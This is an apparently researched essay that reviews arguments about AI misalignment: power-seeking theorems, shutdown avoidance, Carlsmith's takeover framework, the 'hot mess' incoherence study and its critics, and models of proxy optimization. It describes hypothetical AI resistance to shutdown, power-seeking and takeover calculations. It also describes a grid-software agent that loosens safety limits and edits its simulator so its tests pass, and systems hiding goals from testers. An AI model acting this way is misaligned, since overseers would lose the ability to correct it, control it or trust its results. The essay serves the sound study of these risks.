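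| Place worth 4 points | Best door | Number of assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard (shutdown) | First | 6 |
| Loading bay | Second | 6 |
| Workshop | Second | 6 |
| Office | Second | 6 |

The second door is best in 18 of the 24 cases because it leads to three of the four outcomes. This holds even though the robot has no special preference against shutdown.

The same example illustrates the theorem's definition of power. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the best reward the agent could get from it, averaged over the reward functions the agent might have. Behind the first door, the average is 2.5 points. Behind the second, the best place is worth 4 points in 18 cases and 3 points in the other six, so the average is 3.75.

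The theorem extends this reasoning to much larger decision problems. Suppose that, after relabelling the states, the futures available after one action include all those available after another, and that the agent can reach each set only through the corresponding action. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second, however much the agent discounts the future. Shutdown usually puts the agent in a single state it can never leave, so most reward functions, in this sense, favour avoiding shutdown.

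Turner and colleagues then conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

A 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to the conflict over resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes its model universe as a set of separate regions, with an agent that adds up the value of what happens in each. The agent will drain resources from a region it is indifferent to if it can gain more by using them elsewhere. This closely resembles the irrigation system that drained the town's river. In this model, the agent's search for resources is harmful because its goal leaves something out.

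### From useful power to catastrophic power

In both papers, Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence infer an extreme claim from a modest one. Power may be useful for many goals, but agents with those goals may not pursue it, and those that do may not want enough of it to disempower humanity. More money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

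Carlsmith's argument can partly avoid this objection because it requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale and together disempower humanity, not that most intelligent agents want world domination. A misaligned system might also lack the values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. But a defender still has to explain why the misalignment would be so severe. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would have reason to fear it.

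He doubts that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization would produce defects large enough to matter. Many of the standard examples come from very simple systems, while language models learn a lot about human morality. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it proposed sensible research. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the work, and it refused on moral grounds. In the 2024 paper, he criticizes a more general "wise fool" problem, in which theorists imagine agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't.

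The best reply is that an agent can understand a reason without being moved by it. Carlsmith observes that a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Thorstad also separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks his opponents to argue that the motivation will be missing. The GPT-4o exchange can't settle whether the model has that motivation, because a system that wanted to appear safe would give the same answer. This makes the exchange weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the model's morality is false.

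### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad mainly objects that Turner's theorem supports the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown explains why people can't easily stop a system that already aims to disempower humanity, but not why it would have that aim. He makes a similar objection to follow-up work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar on trained agents. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

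A defender can answer that security and power over people are hard to separate when people are trying to switch the system off. The system isn't secure while they can do that, and taking that ability away is already a form of power over them. This gives the system a motive for conflict with its operators, but it doesn't follow that the conflict would spread to everyone else, since the system might hide or bargain instead.

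Thorstad's next objection applies the theorem to a case where it predicts harmless behavior. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the warehouse cupboard contained ten such states and the robot could settle in any of them, the best of the 13 final states would be in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. By Turner's reasoning, most reward functions would now lead the robot to enter Dreamland and stay there. Thorstad argues that either developers have an easy solution or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

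The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as one outcome. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but accepting it means we can no longer use the number of states in a model to tell how many goals favour avoiding shutdown. A defender can still argue that companies will train agents to care about sales, buildings or discoveries, and that such agents will have much more to gain outside Dreamland than in it. The conclusion then still holds for many commercially useful agents, but it depends on an assumption about training that isn't part of the theorem.

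Thorstad's last objection also depends on training. The theorem compares a reward function with versions of itself in which the rewards are swapped between outcomes. Thorstad, to use his own example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, just as he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing. He argues in the 2024 paper that we can't predict what designers will build from a theorem that assumes almost nothing about them.

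A defender has to look at what training leaves undecided. The coin collector learned to run right because running right and getting the coin both fitted its training data. Similarly, training might teach the warehouse robot to prefer the loading bay to the workshop and the workshop to the office, but never include shutdown. Shutdown could then fall in any of four places in the robot's ranking, and the robot would choose it only if it came first. But these places need not be equally likely, and developers could include shutdown in training. So the theorem shows why a gap in training could be dangerous, but only evidence about real training can show how often such gaps occur and how systems fill them.

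### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith conceded in 2021 that power-seeking depends on an agent's circumstances as well as its goals. He wrote that most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he went further, arguing that the classic case for existential risk leans heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many different paths.

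In his later framework, he asks whether a system plans, whether it cares about long-term consequences in the world, and whether it prefers attempting a takeover to the alternatives. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. An attempt with probability p of success is worth 100p to it, so it will prefer to attempt a takeover only if p is above 60%. If p is 99%, it will prefer the attempt even when cooperation is worth 98. The number of paths to takeover also matters, because a system that refuses to kill may still be willing to use fraud or persuasion.

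This helps explain why the two sides in the debate about instrumental convergence reach different conclusions. A system with only slightly more to gain from power may attempt takeover if success is nearly certain. If takeover is risky, the size of the flaw in the system's goals matters much more, as do its scruples and what it can gain by cooperating. Evidence that today's systems rarely seek power would then be a poor guide to how systems would behave if takeover were easy.

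The framework also suggests remedies that don't require a perfect target. Developers can make an attempt to seize power less likely to succeed, or make cooperation more rewarding. Carlsmith's 2021 report compares this to hiring a contractor named Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for his work but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law gives him another reason not to steal. The arrangement works even though Bob's goals differ from his employer's. If Bob were a much better hacker, he might get into the account without anyone noticing, so the safeguards would have to improve along with his abilities.

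## The case that AI systems fit neither account

Both accounts assume that either the AI system or the process that produced it pushes steadily towards a target. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that a system need not pursue what its training rewarded and that the mistakes of current systems often serve no consistent goal. If they are right, safety researchers may be preparing for the wrong kind of failure.

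### What reward does to a system

Alexander Turner, whose theorem about keeping options open supports the power-seeking account, also wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, and textbooks often describe the result as a system that tries to maximize reward. Turner thinks that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent," and that the textbook description confuses the cause of the agent's habits with their aim.

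Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its computations concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes this strengthening. It could seize the button and press it repeatedly, but its training has not strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer puts rubbish away.

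Developers select AI systems for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms must eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner says those proofs don't apply to real agents, which cannot safely try everything.

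Turner limits the argument to one family of training algorithms. He also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and says he had not yet analysed systems that start out as language models. The last gap matters because a language model has learned a great deal about reward from text before it receives any. Thoughts about reward could therefore be among the first that training strengthens.

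Even if Turner is right, his argument is compatible with much of both accounts. The robot that seeks red objects has a goal, and it is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Reward hacking also fits his view, because a coding model can learn to cheat on its tests without having reward as its goal. His reason for expecting the robot to avoid the button is a form of instrumental convergence, since an agent is more likely to achieve most goals if it keeps them. In a note to the essay, his colleague Quintin Pope adds that the AI would probably try to control the button to stop anyone changing its values, which would be power-seeking. A stronger case against both accounts would have to show that AI systems don't pursue anything consistently.

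### Measuring a hot mess

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

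Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct behaviour, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two coding agents each write a program many times, and ten automatic tests check every version. Both agents fail 20% of the tests overall.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
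|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same two tests every time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test at random, 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The researchers associate the first pattern with misalignment and the second with industrial accidents. They used models at or near the frontier in the summer of 2025, along with families of smaller models in several sizes.

| Task | Models | Size of the test |
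|---|---|---|
| GPQA, difficult science questions | Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, Qwen3 | At least 30 answers per question |
| MMLU, general-knowledge questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 | 5,700 questions, 30 answers each |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | 500 tasks, 30 runs each |
| Questions about safety, such as the model's attitude to disconnection | Sonnet 4 and other frontier models | 30 answers per question |
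| Imitating a simple optimizer | New models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters | 4,096 starting points, 2,048 steps each |

The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on all these tasks when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Longer reasoning could be a sign of harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than median reasoning were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

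Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy.

In the optimizer experiment, researchers trained small models to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

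Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 of them left about 3% of it, while bias didn't change. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and average its actions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems may sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They suggest this is because variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and because very few of all possible dynamical systems optimize for a fixed goal. They did not test either explanation.

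### What the critics dispute

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), by the online writer RobertM, objects to the definition of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, yet it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. The problem also appears in the coding example, where an agent that fails each test at random with probability p has an error-incoherence of 1 − p, so cutting its failures from 20% to 2% would raise that figure from 80% to 98%. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a system can't pursue a goal.

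One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The authors revised the paper and their blog post. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, apologized for the hastily written post but maintained that RobertM was wrong about the paper itself.

RobertM also considers the claim about larger models selective. In the Gemma 3 results, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. The results still suggest that developers can't count on size alone to make errors consistent, but they give little reason to expect the most capable systems to make the most incoherent errors.

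The main evidence for that stronger idea was a survey in Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), which the paper reports again. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. One reader objected that this notion of coherence favours simple devices such as thermostats, which seem to pursue a goal only in the narrow conditions they were built for. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

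The result about length is stronger, though critics dispute it too. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a longer chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible. The extra variance might then reflect the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits the multiple-choice results better than the software repairs, which have no list of answers.

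Another critic called the result trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can be consistent, so the rise in error-incoherence with length is a real finding about the pattern of errors. If the random agent in the coding example failed 40% of the time instead of 20%, its error-incoherence would fall from 80% to 60%.

A defender of the paper argued that if training produced a system that was very good at pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time, as the coin collector did when it kept running to the right. Erratic failures would then be some evidence against such a system. One reply was that a skilled agent may vary its behaviour on purpose, like a poker player who bluffs at random. RobertM raised the more serious problem that a system that hid its goal during tests would look friendly while researchers were measuring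 it. The defender called the results "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable AI will be confused or scheming.

### From short tests to long tasks

The coding agents had at most an hour and 250 messages for each task, but an institution might rely on AI systems for years. Whether variance on short tasks is evidence about harm over long ones depends on how errors add up. Suppose an AI agent orders supplies for a hospital. Each order's cost is off by a random amount, typically $100, and the agent also overspends by an average of $1 per order.

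| Orders | Total from the $1 tendency | Typical total from random errors | Share of squared error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 1% |

Over many orders, an agent's random errors partly cancel, but a small tendency to err in one direction adds up. This is true whether one agent places all the orders or a million copies each place one. In a short test, almost all of the agent's error could look like variance, and testers could miss the tendency that eventually causes most of the damage.

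This calculation assumes that each order is independent, but in practice one mistake can lead to the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Runs can exceed 20 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear connection to the model's working memory filling up.

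Lower variance is not always an improvement. *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* points out that a loosely worded instruction can make a model more stable by letting it fall back on a generic response, which may be wrong every time.

So both types of error matter over long periods. A consistent tendency matters most when harm accumulates across many decisions, as in slow proxy capture, and variance when one bad run can do enormous harm.

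### Catastrophe without a planner

A system with no desires could still cause the second kind of disaster, which takes only one failure. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The AI had a sound goal and never sought power. A single accident would also be enough if an AI-run laboratory released a dangerous virus.

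*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, an online post, distinguishes three faults that could cause such accidents. An agent may lose track of a warning it read much earlier, fail to ask the question that would have revealed the danger, or understand the situation and choose badly because its values have a gap. The writer expects gaps in values to be the rarest fault and proposes a way to check. Researchers would repeat the warning just before the agent's decision, then give the agent an easy way to ask for more information. Any remaining failures would suggest a gap in its values. The post reports no results from these tests, so the prediction rests on the writer's experience with coding agents.

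The same writer argues that unreliable agents could bring down a society without any of them scheming. Companies under financial pressure would put mediocre agents into everything, and the constant failures would use up people's capacity to solve problems. As an early sign, the post mentions outages at Amazon's cloud computing service after Amazon encouraged its developers to use an AI coding tool, but it doesn't show that the tool caused them.

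*The Horizon Gap* also cites an argument that misalignment can emerge from the interaction of several agents rather than from the objective of any one of them. For example, purchasing agents at two hospitals might each respond to a drug shortage by ordering extra, which would make the shortage worse.

People can also do the planning that the AI system does in Carlsmith's argument. A small group could make its own plan to seize a government and use an AI system only to break into computers and write propaganda. If the group's control became permanent, most of humanity would lose its say over the future, even though the AI never sought power for itself.

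These examples show that disaster doesn't require a goal-directed AI. It is harder to show that erratic failures would become permanent. A meltdown costs the plant's owner a fortune, so the owner has a strong reason to prevent another. Slow proxy capture gives officials no such reason to act, because the figures they watch keep improving. For incoherence to cause an irreversible catastrophe, either a single accident would have to be large enough to cause one, or society would have to depend so heavily on unreliable systems that it could not replace them.

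### Selection without a coherent system

People who blame misdirected optimization can accept most of this evidence. They reply that the optimization can happen outside the system, because training, markets and repeated attempts can all select for a flawed target even if no single model pursues it coherently.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent from the agent's own pursuit of goals. If an agent stops learning when it is released, the shaping is over, but its effects remain. A coding model might have no consistent aim and still have many habits that training kept because they raised its score. If the score rewards code that looks correct, those habits will tend to favour appearance over correctness, even if individual runs vary widely.

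Hägele and colleagues lend this reply some support. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks involved almost none of the second kind, since a science question has a correct answer. They worry that with a badly specified objective, the second kind would come to dominate as models improved and other errors shrank, so they recommend putting relatively more effort into addressing reward hacking and flawed objectives. Their results are mainly evidence against the claim that AI systems will coherently pursue goals nobody trained them to pursue, and provide little evidence about flawed proxies.

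Companies also have a commercial reason to train incoherence away, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. Several participants in the discussion of RobertM's post made this point, and one noted that the industry already measures progress by how long models can stay on task. RobertM also quotes Claude Opus 4.5, which answers the argument that optimizers are rare among dynamical systems by saying that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them anyway. Companies would have less reason to remove failures that customers don't notice, so the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that don't hurt sales.

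When a system makes many attempts and keeps the best, incoherence can increase optimization pressure. Choosing the best of n drafts works only because the drafts differ, and doubling the spread of their scores would double the winner's average lead over a typical draft. An erratic model combined with a filter that keeps high-scoring outputs can therefore optimize a proxy harder than a consistent model of the same average quality.

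Keeping what works and discarding the rest is most effective when failures have few consequences. A company can throw away bad drafts, but it can't recall a virus once it is released, and a failed takeover would alert the people it was meant to defeat. The reply would also be impossible to refute if its proponents called any process that keeps what works "optimization." To avoid this, they have to predict the direction of the errors.

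Researchers could test that prediction by having many agents buy medicines for simulated hospitals over several years, scoring them on savings but not on how soon the medicines expire. They could then increase the selection pressure, by training longer on the score or by copying the agents that saved most, and record how much medicine expired before use in each run. If misdirected optimization is the main danger, average waste should rise with the pressure, even if different agents cause it in different ways. If incoherence is the main danger, average waste should show no steady trend, and most of the harm should come from scattered runs in which an agent lost track of its task.

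## When leaving something out of the target ends in catastrophe

Even if optimization pushes steadily towards a flawed target, either inside one AI system or through selection among many, the result might be only a little worse than people hoped. Hospital agents that let some medicine expire, for example, are wasteful but not catastrophic. People who see misdirected optimization as the common cause therefore need a reason to expect disaster, and several researchers have looked for one in mathematical models.

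### Trading away what the target omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem Russell described, in which a system sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. The model represents the world as a list of features that people value, each with a lowest possible level. True utility measures how well the world meets the true objective, and it rises whenever any feature rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one feature means lowering another. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

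Their example is a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers choose revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. If the features start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero, the system might take this path:

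| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare capacity left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best mix for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare capacity, without sacrificing anything. Then it trades variety and well-being for revenue and engagement, and for a while people gain from these trades too. The system keeps making them after they stop being worthwhile for people, because they still raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people gained and then lost in this way whichever two features the designers put in the proxy.

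They prove that if the process settles in a final state, every unmentioned feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy, so the process would not have settled. The proof assumes such a trade is always available, so it doesn't cover the irrigation system once the wheat has all the water it can use.

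Taking a feature to its minimum isn't always bad. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to parks and clinics. A town can afford five parks and clinics in total, and each clinic is worth twice as much to residents as a park. A planner who maximizes the number of clinics will build no parks, which is also the best plan for the residents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition that guarantees harm, and settled on compactness. Compactness holds if, for every level of true utility, the set of states that reach that level and are possible with the available resources is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce compactness, because each further unit of a plentiful feature adds less value for the same resources. The town doesn't meet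 the condition, because a clinic is worth two parks no matter how many clinics the town already has.

The main theorem is that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. If a feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually reduce true utility to or below any given level, however low. This holds for any optimization method.

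### How far the omitted feature can fall

Neth's main criticism concerns that last condition. The theorem shows that optimizing a proxy would be terrible if a feature the proxy leaves out could fall very low, but in a given case that feature might not be able to fall that far.

In his example, people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Maximizing happiness takes beauty to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19 and x at about 4.25. True utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32.

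| Starting point (x, y) | True utility at the start | True utility at the highest proxy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 |

The same proxy makes the first world worse and the second slightly better. Compactness holds in both, so it can't explain the difference.

True utility rises in the second world only because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −100, the system would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would end at about −96. The unlimited damage in the theorem comes from trades like this one, where the system accepts an enormous loss in one thing to slightly increase another.

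Neth also thinks compactness excludes too much, because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. If we rescale true utility in the example to run from 0 to 1 and keep every state in the same order, compactness no longer holds, but the system takes the same path and people have the same reasons to regret it.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every state that is best for people keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximizing the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance holds when some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. When this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. Both starting points in the table satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3,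 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them. But if its papers lost all significance, no number of them would make up for the loss.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is meant to explain, because it stipulates that losing the feature would make things worse. The mathematics adds that a system optimizing the proxy will take the feature to its minimum. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the feature. A recommender that eliminates variety gives users a dull website, but a system that used up the breathable air would kill everyone. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that some omissions, though not all, would remove nearly all the value of the future.

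The argument also covers proxies that people don't value at all. Neth points out that the proof works even if true utility depends only on x and the proxy only on y. Suppose people care about happiness and a system maximizes smiles. If the two compete for the same resources, happiness will end at its minimum. This could explain why a world full of microscopic smiley faces would contain no happiness.

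All these results describe where optimization ends, but not how long it takes to get there. From (3, 3), the system can first use spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58, which lifts true utility to 6.58. After that, each gain in happiness is worth less than the beauty given up for it. True utility falls back to its starting value of 6 when happiness reaches 4, so people are worse off than at the start only during the last quarter of a point of happiness. Someone who could measure true utility would have had plenty of opportunity to stop the system before then.

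### Changing the target in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their result no longer holds if people can intervene. They first consider a system that leaves all unmentioned features unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make a system preserve many features that nobody has written down.

They also let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. Replacing the proxy doesn't protect against the worst imaginable system, which might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. The only guaranteed protection is to switch that system off at once. So they assume that the system is efficient, meaning it gives up a feature only when this helps the proxy. People can then build a proxy from the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they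 use, and small changes are sure to be improvements. People choose a new proxy before the system has moved too far.

If the system also holds everything else fixed while it trades between the features that matter most and least, the process converges on the best possible state. But Neth objects that people would have to be able to measure every feature and how much it matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

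His own suggestion is to optimize the best proxy available, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but that can be hard to judge because the harm may appear years later or seem to have another cause. For example, a town whose river is drying up because of irrigation may at first blame a drought.

Each of these remedies depends on people staying in control. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the system to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not to hinder them from changing its proxy. Neth notes that his suggestion works only if AI systems let people switch them off. The model therefore gives some support to Carlsmith's emphasis on systems that resist correction, although the failed monsoon is an exception.

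### How much information a safe target needs

If people can't rely on correcting the target later, they have to get it right at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information this would take. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system achieved them. Such objectives are attractive because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

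One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electrical grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers could forbid either trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

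In the model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designers give the agent a proxy reward. The agent knows how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information between the two rewards is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. A fixed-length message specifying the proxy must be at least that many bits long.

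The minimum depends on three quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold, V | The expected true reward below which the result counts as catastrophic | 0.5 |
| Baseline, b | The average true reward when a capable agent maximizes the best reward function that contains no information about people's values or the environment, plus half the standard deviation of that true reward | 0.01 |
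| Attainability, p | The chance that an agent which knew its environment could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance | 1 in a million |

The threshold can't be higher than the contemporary value, which is the best expected result of a plan made with no information. In this model, catastrophe comes from competence, and an agent that acts at random is safe. A humanoid robot with random settings would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random reward function might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

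According to their first theorem, the expected true reward can reach the threshold only if

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

With the values in the table, the bracket comes to about 2.33 and 1/p is a million. The proxy therefore needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 291 kilobytes, which is less than the plain text of many novels.

To see why attainability matters so much, suppose a host sends a courier out for dinner without knowing which restaurants will be open. If only one in a million is open, the host's list needs about a million names to include an open one. The bracket is roughly the information needed for each name. In the simplest version of the model, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, raising the chance that a listed outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits.

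A demand for 291 kilobytes wouldn't trouble any AI company. For it to become prohibitive, attainability would have to be far lower than one in a million:

| Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 1 in a billion billion | 291 million gigabytes |

A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. At one in a trillion, designers relying on such choices would need about 290 from every person alive. The baseline has much less effect, since lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million multiplies the number of choices needed by only about four.

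Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. If a contingency plan needs millions or billions of outcomes, there is too much to specify. In the formula, a terabyte per outcome would require a baseline of about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That may not be absurd, because almost every random record is nonsense, just as almost every random grid of pixels is noise. But a designer doesn't normally have to specify every detail of a safe outcome.

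What counts as catastrophic also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent that achieves 0.4 counts as catastrophic, although this is 40 times the baseline. In the same example, keeping the expected reward above 0.05 would take only about 60,000 bits. So a proxy may contain too little information to meet a high threshold but enough to avoid near-total loss.

### What the bound assumes

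The first theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns that a blackout in one city is bad learns nothing about a blackout in the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, while rewards in different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the group.

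This change can greatly lower the minimum. Suppose one group contains every outcome in which the grid works and nobody gets hurt, and a capable agent could reach one of those outcomes nine times out of ten. The minimum then falls from 2.3 million bits to less than three.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization will help this much. They argue that in a world without chance events, similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In what they call an extreme form of this assumption, every outcome in a group is attainable in exactly the same environments, so reaching the group is no easier than reaching any one member. The extreme form is reasonable for a group of nearly identical outcomes, but less so for a group as broad as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt", whose members an agent could reach in many different circumstances. The size of the bound therefore depends on how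 broadly a system can generalize about what people value. Thorstad's point that language models learn a great deal about human morality is a reason to expect fairly broad groups.

Both theorems also assume that what an agent can attain gives no evidence of what people want. In reality, people shape their surroundings to suit themselves, so a handrail or a locked door is evidence of what they want. Marklund and colleagues list possible remedies, including having the agent learn from its environment, giving it feedback while it works, and having it ask questions when it is unsure. Their theorems cover only rewards that designers fix in advance.

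Marklund and colleagues also caution that developers of current AI often stop reinforcement learning early and then release a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective while people use it. It might behave as though it were, but the researchers leave the conditions for this to future work. Turner's argument that training on a reward need not produce a system that pursues it applies here. The theorems concern an agent that maximizes its proxy, so little follows from them about one that has only picked up habits from training.

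The agent in the model can remake the world to suit almost any reward function, so it already has enormous power. It has no motive to seek power or stay switched on, and nobody tries to stop it, so catastrophe follows from the proxy and the agent's competence alone. This supports misdirected optimization as the root cause less strongly than it appears to. Like Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values, the model begins after the agent has acquired its influence, so it can't show that acquiring it was unimportant.

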